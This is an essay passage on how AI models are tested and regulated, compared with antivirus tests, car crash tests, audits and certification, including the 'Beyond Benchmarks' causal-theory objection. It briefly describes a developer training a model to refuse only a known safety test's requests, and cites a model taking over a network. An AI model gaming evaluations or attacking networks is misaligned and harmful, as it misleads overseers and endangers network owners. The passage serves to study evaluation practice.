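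In its public evaluations of products that detect intruders, the American non-profit MITRE imitates known hacking groups and tells vendors beforehand which ones. Vendors can prepare for those groups' techniques, so a good result may be weak evidence of how well the product would handle an unfamiliar attacker. MITRE publishes detailed results without ranking the products, and vendors then advertise the figures that favour them.

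### When vendors prepare for the test

In 2015, three testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had been sending them a version of its antivirus product that was configured differently from the one most of its customers used. The test version ran a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender. In the version for Qihoo's main markets, that engine was off by default and Qihoo's own engine was on. The laboratories concluded that ordinary users got considerably less protection and withdrew the product's awards for that year.

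Every score may have been accurate for the product in the laboratory, but it was a mistake to assume that customers had the same product. The simplest precaution is to test a copy obtained as an ordinary customer would obtain it. AI testers can do this with the public version of a model, but not with a safeguards-off version, which nobody can buy. They could instead give both versions the same harmless programming tasks and look for unexpected differences, although a developer could still adjust the model in ways those tasks would not reveal.

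A vendor can also prepare for a test without submitting a special version of its product. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began a crash test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their designs in response. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one protected the passenger well enough for a good rating.

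The carmakers had made real improvements, but some had made them mainly where the institute measured. An AI developer could do the same by training a model to refuse the requests in a known safety test. Testers can respond by sometimes changing the kind of task, as the institute did.

### The causal-theory objection

Crash tests are also the main example in a more fundamental objection to testing AI. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a regulatory test works only if a causal theory connects its result to later performance, and that deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, has no such theory.

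Their example for cars is Newton's second law,

F = m × a

where F is force, m is mass and a is acceleration. In a slower crash, the car loses speed less violently, so the force on it is smaller. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should therefore also protect them in the same kind of crash at 30 km/h, and regulators don't need to test every speed. In medicine, dosing by body weight plays a similar role. A trial on patients of a certain weight tells doctors something about future patients of that weight, because there is a reason to think that weight affects how the body handles the drug.

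A deep-learning model learns statistical patterns by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably say which patterns produced a given answer. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with six requests, three dangerous and three safe. The word "help" happens to appear in all three dangerous requests and in none of the safe ones. A toy that refused any request containing "help" would get a perfect score but would still answer a dangerous request without that word. Adding more requests would rule out this shortcut, but the model might have learned another that nobody had thought of.

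Proving mathematically how a model will behave is hard. Even checking that a model will begin a sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore suggest requiring human oversight wherever an error would be too dangerous, however well the model scores, and warning labels for less risky uses.

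Stanovsky and colleagues overstate the contrast between cars and deep learning. Newton's law covers changes of speed, but it did not reveal that the passenger's side of an SUV was weaker than the driver's. Doctors also rely on some drugs without knowing how they work. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulation in these fields is imperfect, but reply that a failure there leads scientists to correct their theory, while deep learning has no theory to correct.

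Statistics can also support some predictions without a causal theory. Suppose a tester draws 3,700 requests at random from a model's real use and finds no dangerous answers. The upper end of the exact 95% interval for the failure rate is then about 0.1%. This estimate holds as long as people keep using the model in the same way and the developer hasn't trained it on those requests. At a 0.1% failure rate, a model that handles a million requests a day would still give 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The estimate is also almost useless for predicting how often an attacker would succeed, because an attacker will search for requests that work instead of choosing them at random.

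The objection is therefore strong against claims that a model is safe, but much weaker against claims that a model is dangerous. A developer who says that no user can get a model to attack a hospital is making a claim about every possible request, including those nobody has tried. But one real case is enough to show that a model can take over a particular network. People can accept that GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy without knowing how the model works internally.

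Stanovsky and colleagues limit their argument to malfunctions, so this reply doesn't contradict them. Their main remedy, having a person approve each action of a company's own AI system, would not help much with dangerous abilities, because a criminal who uses a model to break into networks won't follow that rule.

Extending a demonstration of danger to other networks still requires some theory. Testers have a rough equivalent of the rule about slower crashes. Removing a defence should rarely make a network harder to attack, so a model that beats a network with a certain defence will very probably beat the same network without it. The reverse doesn't follow, and success on one network doesn't imply success on a network with a different design.

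A developer has no equally simple rule for showing that its model is below a threshold. A model that fails on a weakly defended network will probably fail on the same network with more defences, but only if the first failure reflected its real ability.

### How the fields compare

The table sets these arrangements beside AISI's current testing of AI models.

| Field | What the tester can examine | Who pays | What the public sees | Can it block a product? |
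|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification (US) | Designs and test results, often through the maker's authorised employees | The government for FAA staff, the maker for its own employees | The approval and its conditions | Yes |
| EU notified bodies | Technical files, factories and samples | The maker | Usually the certificate, not the full assessment | Yes, where the law requires a certificate |
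| Financial audits (US) | The company's accounts and records | The audited company | The auditor's opinion, and part of the PCAOB's inspection reports | No, but a listed company must have an audit |
| Penetration tests | Whatever the client allows | The client | Usually nothing | No |
| Cryptographic validation | The product, its design documents and its code | The vendor | The certificate and a description of the product | Only for certain government uses |
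| Antivirus tests | The finished product | Often the vendors | Scores for each product | No |
| Insurers' crash tests (US) | Finished cars | Insurers | Ratings for each car | No |
| AISI's tests of AI models | The model, with safeguards off if the developer agrees | British taxpayers | The reports that AISI publishes | No |
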